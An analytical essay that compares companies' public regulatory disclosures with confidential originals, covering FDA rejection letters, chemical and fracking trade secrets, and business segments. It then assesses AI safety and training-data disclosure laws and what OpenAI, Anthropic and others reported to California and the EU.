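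Redactions make the scores even harder to interpret, because companies often remove the names and numbers that the programs count. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, at least once a year and to publish reports on the results. Companies may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send the European Commission the complete report and their reasons for the removals. A program that scored only the public version could not distinguish a detailed report with its figures removed from one that never had figures.

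Human readers face the same difficulty. After platforms published their first reports in late 2024, a coalition of civil-society groups complained that the reports contained too little data to judge whether the platforms' safeguards worked. The coalition had no access to the complete reports, where the Commission could look for that data.

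## Public reports compared with the confidential originals: medicines, chemicals and business segments

The groups that criticised the platforms' reports could not read the complete versions, but a few researchers have seen what companies in other industries left out. Staff at the American drug regulator compared companies' announcements with the regulator's confidential letters, and accounting researchers used plant records that companies had given to the census office. Nobody outside the industry has the complete recipes for fracking fluids, but companies mark the ingredients they withhold, so researchers can at least count them.

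### Rejected drugs

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Until recently the agency kept most letters about unapproved drugs confidential, so doctors, patients and investors had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one. A listed company must tell investors about material events, which often include a rejection, but it decides how much of the letter to disclose.

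Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at FDA, and five colleagues could read both the confidential letters and the companies' press releases. They divided 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into 687 statements about problems with the drugs. According to Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, the press releases matched 93 of these statements, or 14%. The average letter contained about 11 statements, and Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) reports a median of one match. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and 13 of the press releases that were issued gave none of FDA's reasons.

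Companies disclosed some kinds of problem much more often than others, as figures from Gaffney and from the trade publication Pink Sheet (2015) show:

| What FDA told the company | How often | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| It should run a new clinical trial | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| Manufacturing was deficient | 63 statements | 16 (25%) |
| The evidence that the drug works was deficient | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
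| There were safety problems | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| There were problems with clinical pharmacology, such as dosing | 82 statements | 6 (7%) |
| More patients died on the drug than in the comparison group | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

Clinical Informatics News suggests that companies mentioned new trials so often because a trial implies a clear way forward. But trials are expensive and slow, so investors probably needed to know about them more than anything else.

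The manufacturing figure fits poorly with the proprietary-cost explanation. A company protecting its know-how should be especially careful about how it makes the drug, yet companies disclosed manufacturing problems more readily than doubts about whether the drug worked. A factory fault is easier to fix than an ineffective drug, so it is relatively good news. But a company can admit that a factory failed an inspection without revealing its process, so the figure doesn't prove that secrecy was unimportant.

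There is no sign that companies were more secretive about drugs that work in a new way, though such drugs should especially interest competitors. Companies disclosed at least one of FDA's reasons for 14 of 20 such drugs, compared with 23 of 41 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The deaths are the most troubling omission. A rival developing a similar drug would want to know about them, so a company could sincerely claim that disclosure would help a competitor. But disclosure would also benefit patients in the rival's trials, possibly a great deal, so even real competitive harm would be a very poor reason to withhold the information.

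In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, the pharmaceutical lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015) object that Lurie's team did not measure which of FDA's reasons were material. A press release that reports the one decisive reason and omits ten minor ones would match only one statement in eleven, although investors might have learned what they needed. This is a good objection to the 14% figure, but it is much weaker against the omission of deaths or the 13 press releases that matched none of FDA's statements.

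Karst and Torrente also point out that the study doesn't show how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. Legal duties still seem to have made some difference. Companies mentioned 33 of the rejections in both a press release and an SEC filing, and seven of those filings contained more information from the letter than the press release did. MedPage Today (2015) reports that listed companies announced rejections more often than others and passed on more of FDA's reasons. But Lurie told the outlet that only a minority of press releases clearly stated that the company could not yet sell the drug.

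FDA's researchers were not neutral either, since their agency had wanted to publish the letters since at least 2010. Karst and Torrente suspect that it was tired of keeping quiet while companies called its decisions arbitrary. They also argue that the letters would help competitors, who already monitor public listings of some drug studies. That seems plausible, particularly for a company trying to avoid another's mistakes. But Clinical Informatics News notes that the European regulator must publish its reasons for rejecting drugs, which makes it harder to argue that publication does unbearable harm.

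### Applications that FDA would not review

FDA can also refuse to review an application that is too deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison for 103 of these refusals. Companies disclosed only 16 of the refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons FDA gave. About 85% of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies, so missing paperwork does not explain why companies disclosed so few.

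Companies had announced 82% of the rejections in Lurie's sample but only 16% of these refusals. One reason may be that investors often know roughly when the FDA will decide on a drug and notice if the company says nothing. But they may not know that a company has submitted an application. In Dye's model, a firm can hide bad news for the same reason: readers aren't sure it has any news. The samples differ in other ways, though. The refusals include applications for new uses of existing drugs, which may have mattered less to investors.

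### FDA publishes the letters itself

In July 2025 FDA put more than 200 rejection letters in a public database. The release covered only drugs that FDA had since approved, and Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, notes that most of the letters were already public.

The more important release came that September, when FDA published 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes this as the first public access to such letters. FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly. It said in its announcement that it wanted companies to give investors complete information. Lurie had measured companies' failure to do so ten years earlier.

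RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* quotes a lawyer who feared that the policy broke FDA's own disclosure regulations. In April 2026 FDA stopped publishing the letters after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). The company wanted FDA to give drug makers a larger role in the process and to redact all confidential information. FDA resumed in July with 14 letters, the most recent about a cancer treatment whose developer announced the rejection the same day.

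FDA has also asked Congress for explicit authority to publish information from the letters. It planned a rule that would end the presumption that even the existence of an application is confidential. Laurent (2026), in *FDA Complete Response Letter Database*, gives October 2026 as the date for the formal proposal.

The petition mostly concerns which passages FDA should remove and who should help choose them. If FDA can delete a formula and still explain why it rejected the drug, the formula was never a good reason to withhold the explanation. Outsiders can now study how often FDA can do this. They can also repeat Lurie's comparison using the letters sent since September 2025. If companies disclose many more of FDA's reasons when they expect the letters to be published, their earlier silence depended largely on nobody being able to check.

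### Chemical secrets that expire

The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make or import. A company can claim that a chemical's name, structure or use is confidential, in which case EPA may not release it.

Companies used to claim confidentiality almost automatically. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained at least one confidentiality claim. It also cited a 1992 EPA study that had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. EPA was challenging only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those.

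A company that has not yet started selling a new chemical has an obvious reason to hide it from competitors, so the 95% is not strong evidence that claims were unjustified. The withdrawals are stronger evidence, because they show that companies made claims they were unwilling to defend. However, EPA presumably challenged the claims it thought weakest, so the withdrawals don't show what share of all claims was unjustified. With so few challenges, a company had little reason to ask whether each claim was necessary, and a cautious lawyer would have advised claiming everything as confidential.

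Congress changed these incentives in 2016. Companies must now substantiate most confidentiality claims when they make them, and EPA must decide whether many of those claims are valid, according to EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*. Most claims expire after ten years. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) set out the procedures for substantiating, maintaining and withdrawing claims.

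The first claims reached their ten-year limit in June 2026. That April, EPA had published a list of 294 claims due to expire by the end of July, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). The law firm Steptoe, in *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation*, expects several thousand submissions to reach the limit by the end of 2027.

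J. J. Keller's *EPA publishes first round of expiring TSCA CBI claims* (2026) notes that a company can ask for up to ten more years of confidentiality but has to make its case again. Advice in the National Law Review is that companies should not reuse their old justifications, but should explain specifically why disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and why competitors could not readily discover the information another way. The SEC, by contrast, loosened its rules over the same years. It stopped approving redactions in advance, then dropped the requirement to argue competitive harm.

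Under the American chemical law, a confidentiality claim also ends unless the company asks to extend it, as EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* explains. EPA reviews the request, so the company needs a reason for secrecy that the agency will accept. Under the European sustainability rules, a company reconsiders its omissions every year but can keep renewing them on its own judgment.

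The share of claims that companies renew will be useful evidence, but hard to interpret. A company may let a claim lapse because the chemical was never much of a secret, because a real secret lost its value over ten years, or because it overlooked the deadline. EPA sends direct notices, but its public list identifies claims by case number, not company name, so Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* advises companies to check the numbers against their own records. A high renewal rate would also be ambiguous unless EPA rejected a substantial share of the requests or published enough of its reasoning to show that it could have done so.

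### Fracking fluids

Fracking companies use FracFocus, an online registry that state regulators' organisations set up in 2011, to report the chemicals they pump into each well. Disclosure was voluntary at first, but 23 states now require it, according to *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024). A company can withhold an ingredient by marking it as a trade secret. FracFocus says on its *Trade Secrets* page that it cannot verify whether such a claim is justified.

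Companies have often used this option. An Energy Department task force found secrecy claims for 16% of entries in the second half of 2013, according to Trellis. Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says* reports that EPA had put the share at about 10% in the data it examined. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that companies had withheld 18% of 3.8 million ingredient records.

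Complete lists are rarer than these shares suggest. Companies withheld about six of the roughly 35 ingredient records on the average form in Trickey and colleagues' data, and almost nine in ten forms were missing at least one. A scientist who finds an unfamiliar chemical in a drinking-water well cannot rule out fracking as the source if even one ingredient is missing.

Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports that companies made more secrecy claims after 2013, even as more states required disclosure forms. Two Harvard researchers who examined more than 96,000 of these forms had expected them to become more complete as more states required them. The companies that volunteered information early may have been more open than those that had to be forced.

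The Energy Department task force thought companies were afraid that the traditional form, which lists each commercial product together with its ingredients, would reveal too much to competitors. For example, listing the ingredients of Halliburton's corrosion inhibitor HAI-404M under its name gives competitors much of the recipe. The task force proposed two separate lists, one of the products and one of all the chemicals in the well. Residents and scientists could still see every chemical, but competitors could not easily tell which product it came from.

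This "systems approach" is a good test of the proprietary-cost explanation because it removes the stated harm while keeping most of the information the public needs. FracFocus made it the default in 2016, though companies could still choose the traditional form. Trickey and colleagues compared the share of each kind of form that withheld at least one ingredient:

| Period | Ingredients listed under each product | Ingredients listed separately |
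|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 change | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The very promising early result came from only 1,036 forms, filed by companies that had chosen separate lists when few others did. These companies were probably more eager than most to disclose. Once separate lists became the default, companies used them without giving up their secrecy claims, and the advantage disappeared within three years.

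Some companies may have begun withholding information less often after moving to separate lists. Among those with enough forms before and after the switch, the 33 that moved entirely to separate lists withheld something on 92% of forms before and 78% after. For the 50 that kept the traditional form, the share fell from 98% to 95%. But the companies chose whether to switch, and Trickey and colleagues found that states and companies that used more separate lists did not withhold less overall.

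Trickey and colleagues' measure could also miss an improvement, because a company that used to withhold ten ingredients and now withholds one still counts as withholding. They chose it because one withheld entry, such as "surfactant mixture", may stand for several chemicals, which makes the entries hard to count. The measure is sensible for judging safety, since one missing chemical may be the dangerous one, but it is a harsh test of whether the new format helped.

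Still, if companies had kept ingredients secret mainly for fear of reverse engineering, separate lists should have made a larger and more lasting difference. Perhaps the name of a new chemical is valuable even without the product it belongs to. The drilling company may not know every ingredient, since its suppliers can claim secrecy too. Or companies may have marked ingredients as secret out of habit, and no one made them stop. Pennsylvania drillers copied each other's mixtures, so some of the secrets were valuable, but not necessarily all of them.

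Underhill and colleagues' figures suggest that habit is at least part of the explanation. Using somewhat different data and methods from Trickey's team, they found that the share of forms with a secrecy claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. On some of these forms, companies withheld a chemical's official identification number as a trade secret but named the chemical in another box, for instance as ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze ingredient. Withholding the number could hardly keep the chemical secret from competitors when its name was on the same form. The names in that box are often vague or wrong, so a few of these cases may be errors, but a company protecting a valuable secret would presumably have been more careful.

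The total weight of the withheld substances also rose, from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. The increase is less serious than it sounds, because companies fracked fewer wells but used far more fluid in each. They also increasingly claimed secrecy for proppants, the sand or ceramic grains that hold the cracks open, which are much heavier than the other ingredients. Some proppants have new coatings that may be real trade secrets, and some of those coatings can be toxic. The median weight of other withheld chemicals rose too, from 275 pounds per record to 1,689.

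### Businesses inside a total

Companies can withhold information about their business segments by combining them. Suppose the steelmaker sells €1 billion of plate at a profit of €200 million, and €1 billion of pipes at a loss of €100 million. If it reports them as a single steel business, readers see a profit of €100 million on sales of €2 billion, a margin of 5%. The combined figures hide plate's 20% margin from competitors and the loss on pipes from shareholders.

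American companies once had to report results by industry, which left them free to define an industry broadly. In 1997 the American accounting board adopted SFAS 131, which required companies to report results for the segments their managers used to run the business. Companies also restated earlier results on the new basis, so Berger and Hann could compare two reports on the same company for the same year. The restated reports contained more segments and showed that some companies were in more lines of business than investors had been able to see.

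Berger and Hann found that companies lost market value when they went from reporting one segment to reporting several. *Segment Disclosure Transparency and Internal Capital Market Efficiency* takes this as a sign of hidden management problems, such as profitable divisions subsidising weak ones. Altieri found in *Agency Costs of Debt in Conglomerate Firms* that these companies' bond spreads, the extra interest they pay over safer borrowers, rose by 12% relative to similar companies with a single business. For example, a spread of 2 percentage points would have become 2.24.

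The fall in value doesn't show why the companies had hidden their segments, because investors would also value a company less if they expected new competitors to enter its most profitable business. The lenders' reaction points more towards management as the reason. Borrowing costs rose most for companies whose cash flows varied widely between divisions, which gives managers more scope to move money around in ways that hurt lenders.

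Berger and Hann's 2007 study reasoned that a company worried about competitors would hide segments with unusually high profits, whereas managers worried about the company's owners would hide those with unusually low profits. *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting* reports that the newly revealed segments were underperforming, which supports the agency explanation, that managers were hiding poor results from owners. It contrasts this with a 2005 study by Botosan and Stanford, who found that hidden segments were in less competitive industries. They took this as support for proprietary costs, because a company with little competition has high profits to protect.

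The two findings may be compatible. A business that earns little despite facing few competitors is particularly embarrassing for managers to report, and it would appear in both studies. Berger and Hann's evidence seems somewhat stronger because it concerns the profits that managers were hiding. Botosan and Stanford's argument depends on measuring competition correctly, and measures based on industry concentration have often misled researchers.

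### Companies that had complained beforehand

Many companies had lobbied against the segment rule, arguing that it would help their competitors. Ying Zhou tested whether they were right and describes the results in *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Zhou cites a study that gave good reason to doubt such arguments. It found that companies opposing a rule on reporting stock options as an expense warned of damage to their business, but their executives mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny of their own pay.

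The companies that complained about the segment rule tended to be profitable and growing, to face more competition and to spend more on research than other companies. They were also less likely to be wasting money on weak divisions. Some of them did not have to change their segments, because the board softened the final rule. Zhou could therefore compare companies that had to disclose more with companies that had made the same complaint but did not have to.

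After the rule took effect, performance declined at companies that had to change their reporting relative to those that did not, though the two groups had not been diverging before. The affected companies' sales grew more slowly and their profit margins shrank, but they used their assets as efficiently as before. Companies with unusually high margins seem to have cut prices to defend their market share, and those without such margins lost more market share.

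Competitive harm should produce this pattern. If exposure had instead forced managers to sell their worst divisions, sales growth would also have slowed, but margins should have risen. Zhou also found a decline among companies that had not lobbied themselves but whose industry associations had objected. In industries whose associations had stayed silent, companies that had to change their reporting did no worse than the others, so the associations apparently knew where disclosure would do harm.

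The comparison is imperfect because the companies that could keep their old segments may have organised their businesses differently from the start. Customers also probably gained some of what companies lost, through lower prices. But the comparison still shows that a complaint about competitive harm can be true even when the same rule exposed a good deal of bad management at other companies. The companies that complained loudest and those with the worst hidden segments may largely have been different companies.

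### Segment reports checked against census records

SFAS 131 still left companies some choice about which businesses to combine in their segment reports. In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan studied how companies used that choice by comparing segment reports with the confidential plant-level data that companies must give the US Census Bureau. They grouped each company's plants by detailed industry code, called each group a "pseudo-segment", and checked whether the company had reported it as a separate segment or combined it into a larger one.

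If the steelmaker had three plate mills and two pipe factories, it would have two pseudo-segments. The researchers could see both in the census data even if its annual report listed only "steel". The census data therefore let them study companies that never revealed their separate businesses, whereas Berger and Hann could study only those that SFAS 131 had made to reveal them.

Companies were more likely to combine pseudo-segments when reporting them separately would have revealed more damaging information to competitors or to shareholders, and when the rules gave them more discretion. Concerns about competitors and about shareholders both mattered at companies that reported several segments. At companies that reported only one, the researchers found no evidence of the concern about shareholders (the agency motive).

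That last result is hard to reconcile with the companies that lost value when SFAS 131 exposed their hidden segments. Perhaps the new rule had already forced the worst cases to disclose, leaving mainly companies with competitive reasons to report a single segment. A pseudo-segment is also only a statistical category. If the steelmaker really runs its plate and pipe factories as one business, the rule requires it to combine them, and neither motive is needed to explain why it does.

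### Different secrets, different motives

The four cases support different explanations partly because the missing information differs:

| What companies withheld | Evidence of competitive reasons | Evidence of hidden bad news | Effect of changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's reasons for rejecting drugs | Weak: companies with novel drugs were no more secretive | Strong, especially for deaths | FDA has published letters since 2025; the effect on companies' announcements is still open |
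| Chemicals under the 2016 law | Plausible for new products | Little direct evidence | Most claims now need support and expire; first expiries in June 2026 |
| Fracking ingredients | Some: drillers copied each other | Little direct evidence; habit fits better | Separate lists helped at first, then the effect faded |
| Business segments | Good: complaining companies later lost sales and margins | Good: hidden segments underperformed | Companies reported more segments |

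Every statement in an FDA rejection letter is bad news to some degree, so researchers knew that any statement a drug company omitted was unfavourable. For the same reason, the study can't show whether companies are equally secretive about good news from the FDA, which a fair test of the proprietary-cost explanation would need. In the fracking data, by contrast, researchers can see that an ingredient is missing but not whether it was valuable, toxic or neither.

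The segment rule reduced withholding by tying the public report to one that already existed inside the company. Managers could still combine some businesses in the report, but they could no longer define an industry however they liked, and an auditor could compare the published segments with the ones the board used. FracFocus changed only the layout of its form. Companies still decided what counted as a secret, nobody checked their decisions, and withholding a chemical was as easy as before. A safer way to disclose will not achieve much if companies can still withhold information so easily.

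The 2016 chemical law tries to deal with that by making companies defend their secrets to an agency that has seen them, while FDA's new policy is to publish the agency's own account and leave companies to object. FDA's approach doesn't require judging a company's motives, but it works only where the authority has written down the important facts itself, and no regulator writes a yearly account of the problems in a business segment like the steelmaker's pipe business.

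People who read the originals may also be unable to say which company withheld what. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company in Lurie's study had released its letter. FDA's researchers could report that companies had not disclosed higher death rates in six of seven cases, but they could not name the drugs. The census researchers worked under a similar restriction, which also matters for outsiders who read unredacted AI risk reports. These readers can tell the public how much is missing, and perhaps why, without being free to disclose the missing information.

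## AI reporting laws and the first documents published under them

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety documents and has required most companies that offer generative AI to describe their training data. New York and Illinois have adopted safety laws much like California's, and the European Union regulates both safety and training data. Several companies have answered nearly the same questions under two sets of rules, so outsiders can sometimes learn what a company left out of one document by reading another.

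### What the safety laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. They must follow this framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and the results.

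Other documents go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these documents through records requests. Developers have a good reason to want this secrecy, since competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do. But officials receive the developer's own summary of the assessment, so even they depend on what the developer chose to include.

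A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53's redaction rule is stricter than IFRS S1, which requires no reason for an omission, and closer to the SEC's rule for contracts. However, the SEC lets companies redact only immaterial information, and SB 53 has no similar condition. A developer could lawfully redact a test result central to judging how dangerous a model is, if this is necessary to protect a trade secret. This could easily happen, because what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what reviewers need to judge a model's risk, according to a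 source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the state amended the act to resemble SB 53. It requires much the same frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and it allows redactions on the same grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers must describe and justify redactions "where possible". New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Detailed rules could leave less room for generic answers, but the department may choose not to write them.

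Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. According to the National Law Review, the governor signed the law in July 2026 and it takes effect in 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an annual audit until 2028. The auditor must be independent, have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and judge whether the developer substantially complies with the law. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report, and send both to the state. Based on that description, the auditor may be the only outsider who routinely sees the full text.

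An audit of this kind can reveal that a developer broke a specific commitment, but it is much less useful when the commitment is vague. If a framework commits a developer to "appropriate" safeguards, almost any safeguards will comply. Developers may also resist detailed public findings. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

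The European Union's AI Act covers a wider group, requiring all providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess risks and report incidents. The European Commission and the member states have accepted a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that follow its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive information. In California, by contrast, developers keep the full documents in their own files unless the state asks for them.

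The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply to new models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Soon afterwards, the Commission used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

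The United States has no equivalent federal law. The newsletter thezvi discusses proposed federal bills, including a draft from Anthropic that would override much of the state legislation. For now, developers face these rules:

| Law | What developers publish | What they send to officials | What they may leave out of public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, if they describe and justify each redaction |
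| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, but with faster incident reports | The same |
| Illinois (from 2027, with the main duties from 2028) | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Incident reports; the published audit documents | Parts of the audit report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (since August 2025) | Summary of training content; some summaries of safety documents | Full safety frameworks and model reports; incident reports | Commercially sensitive information |
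| California, AB 2013 (since January 2026) | Summary of training data | Nothing | No redaction procedure, but a "high-level" summary is enough |

The duty to explain a redaction applies only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. A developer that writes "we use a range of evaluations" has nothing to redact or justify, and no unredacted version to keep for five years. Strict conditions on redaction can therefore encourage generic wording, unless the law also requires specific answers. The number of declared redactions would be a poor measure of how much a framework omits.

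### Twelve questions about training data

The clearest test so far is AB 2013, California's law on training data, which is now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*. It applies to generative AI systems that companies have released to Californians since 2022. Developers must post documentation on their websites, including a high-level summary of the datasets they used. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve categories of information the summary must cover:

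- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and when it first used them.
- **Content:** the number of data points, their types, and whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Use:** how the data serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, which AI models generate.

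OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. It says the data comes from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, and AI models. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (small pieces of text or other data) and "may" include copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Apart from the company name and dates, most of the statement would fit any large competitor.

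Anthropic's statement is longer and answers the questions one by one. In it, the company says that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits and copies websites, and that personal information appears in the data only incidentally. But Goodwin points out that neither company names any dataset. Much smaller developers also described their data in general terms. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) attributes its data to "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description that covers almost any data.

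Anthropic's statement was longer than OpenAI's but in some respects less informative. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic did not meet even the law's minimum requirements. For the dates of collection, Anthropic referred readers to its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not contain them. Neither the statement nor the card gave the date when the company first used the data. OpenAI's five-paragraph statement gave a year for each date. Anthropic also wrote that its data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

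Johnston ran Anthropic's statement through software that detects AI-written text, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Johnston also asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to write a vague policy for an imaginary AI company, and got documents that resembled the real one, with some nearly identical phrases. The detector's result is not proof, and a company can use AI to write an accurate document. But the experiment is a useful test of whether a disclosure is generic, because a model that knew nothing about the imaginary company's data could produce much the same text. It also suggests that Anthropic may have put little effort into the statement, which would make it less likely that the company carefully weighed what competitors could learn from it.

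### Why the law gets weak answers

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fault the design of AI data transparency laws for three gaps: between a law's aims and the information it requires, between the duty to disclose and its enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in what companies do.

The first gap is that AB 2013 requires only a description of the training data. If a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book, a statement that the data "may" include copyrighted works doesn't help her. She would need to submit the title and get a yes or no answer, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. They found no current policy that requires it. Someone would also need access to the training data to confirm the answer.

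The wording of AB 2013 partly reflects the industry's objections. The bill originally required "a description" of the datasets. Opponents complained about technical difficulty, vague definitions and weak protection for trade secrets, and legislators changed the phrase to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. The law therefore already makes concessions to trade secrecy. A company may give a broad range, but it must still include the date when it first used the data.

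Enforcement is also weak. AB 2013 doesn't make any agency responsible for enforcing it, so Shen and colleagues expect California's Attorney General to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, which is difficult to show. A copyright owner might have lost money because a company copied a book, but probably not because the company failed to disclose the copying on its website. By comparison, fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

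A truthful, detailed disclosure could cost a company much more than the penalty for breaking the disclosure law. If it names a collection of pirated books, the books' authors have evidence for a lawsuit. Johnston notes that Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data, an amount equal to the maximum California penalty for 600,000 violations. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers may rationally prefer to break the law.

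Withholding information to avoid a copyright suit looks most like legal caution, one of the three usual explanations for withholding, but it doesn't fit neatly. Legal caution usually concerns how a court might later read a forecast, while this concerns what the company has already done. The other two explanations fit less well. The omission does not protect against competitive harm, because authors are not competitors. It does hide conduct that the company would rather not discuss, but this isn't a conflict between managers and owners, because shareholders have as much reason as managers to avoid a suit.

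In an appendix on compliance, Shen and colleagues compare the statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and rate Anthropic's as the most detailed. Google posted one brief statement for services from advertising to YouTube, but was somewhat more direct than the others, stating that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information. The researchers find none of the statements specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to give anyone grounds to demand that the companies change how they train their models.

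A standard format makes disclosures easier to compare but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. AI policymakers often use nutrition labels as a model, yet in 1994 the FDA found that 48% of the products it sampled had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling.

### What the same companies told Europe

The European Union does use a standard format. Its template has separate boxes for each kind of data and fixed ranges for the amounts, so a company cannot simply write that it uses a lot of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 can be compared with what the companies told California:

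| | OpenAI in California | OpenAI in the EU | Anthropic in California | Anthropic in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | "Billions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Datasets named | None | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018 | March 2013 to May 2026, for crawled data | Varies by model | March 2024 to July 2026, for crawled data |
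| Websites crawled most | Not asked | Categories only | Not asked | Categories, and endings such as .com |

Anthropic's California disclosure said that its datasets contain billions of tokens. Ten trillion is ten thousand billion, so that figure was either very old or very misleading. It was probably misleading even for earlier models, since Johnston points out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A dataset of trillions of tokens does literally contain billions, but describing it that way greatly understates its size.

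Competitive harm does not explain these omissions well. Learning that both companies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would hardly help a competitor, and neither would a range with no upper limit. The companies disclosed both facts when filling in a form that called for them, which suggests that California's loosely written questions were a large part of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because each European summary covers one recent model, while the California statements cover every system since 2022. But a company with many models could easily have given a range for each.

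Anthropic also disclosed a source on the European form that it had left out in California. Johnston had noticed that the California statement mentioned web pages and commercial suppliers but not the company's programme of buying and scanning books. Under "other sources of data" on the European form, Anthropic wrote that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". A catch-all question like this makes it harder for a company to justify leaving out a source that the form doesn't list. Johnston also suspected that Anthropic had left out audio data, but was wrong according to the European summary, which marks audio as not applicable to Claude Opus 5.

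OpenAI told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary gives a collection period that starts in 2013, before the company existed. Both statements could be true if the 2013 date refers to pages that someone else originally collected. Neither document explains what its date measures, so readers can't tell whether this is the case.

Both companies also gave Europe generic answers to the most sensitive question, which websites they took the most data from. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must list these sites, and the European Commission's template calls for large companies to give the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. OpenAI answered with categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic also gave categories and added that it used addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.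 Neither company said in its summary that it had left out the names, or gave a reason for doing so.

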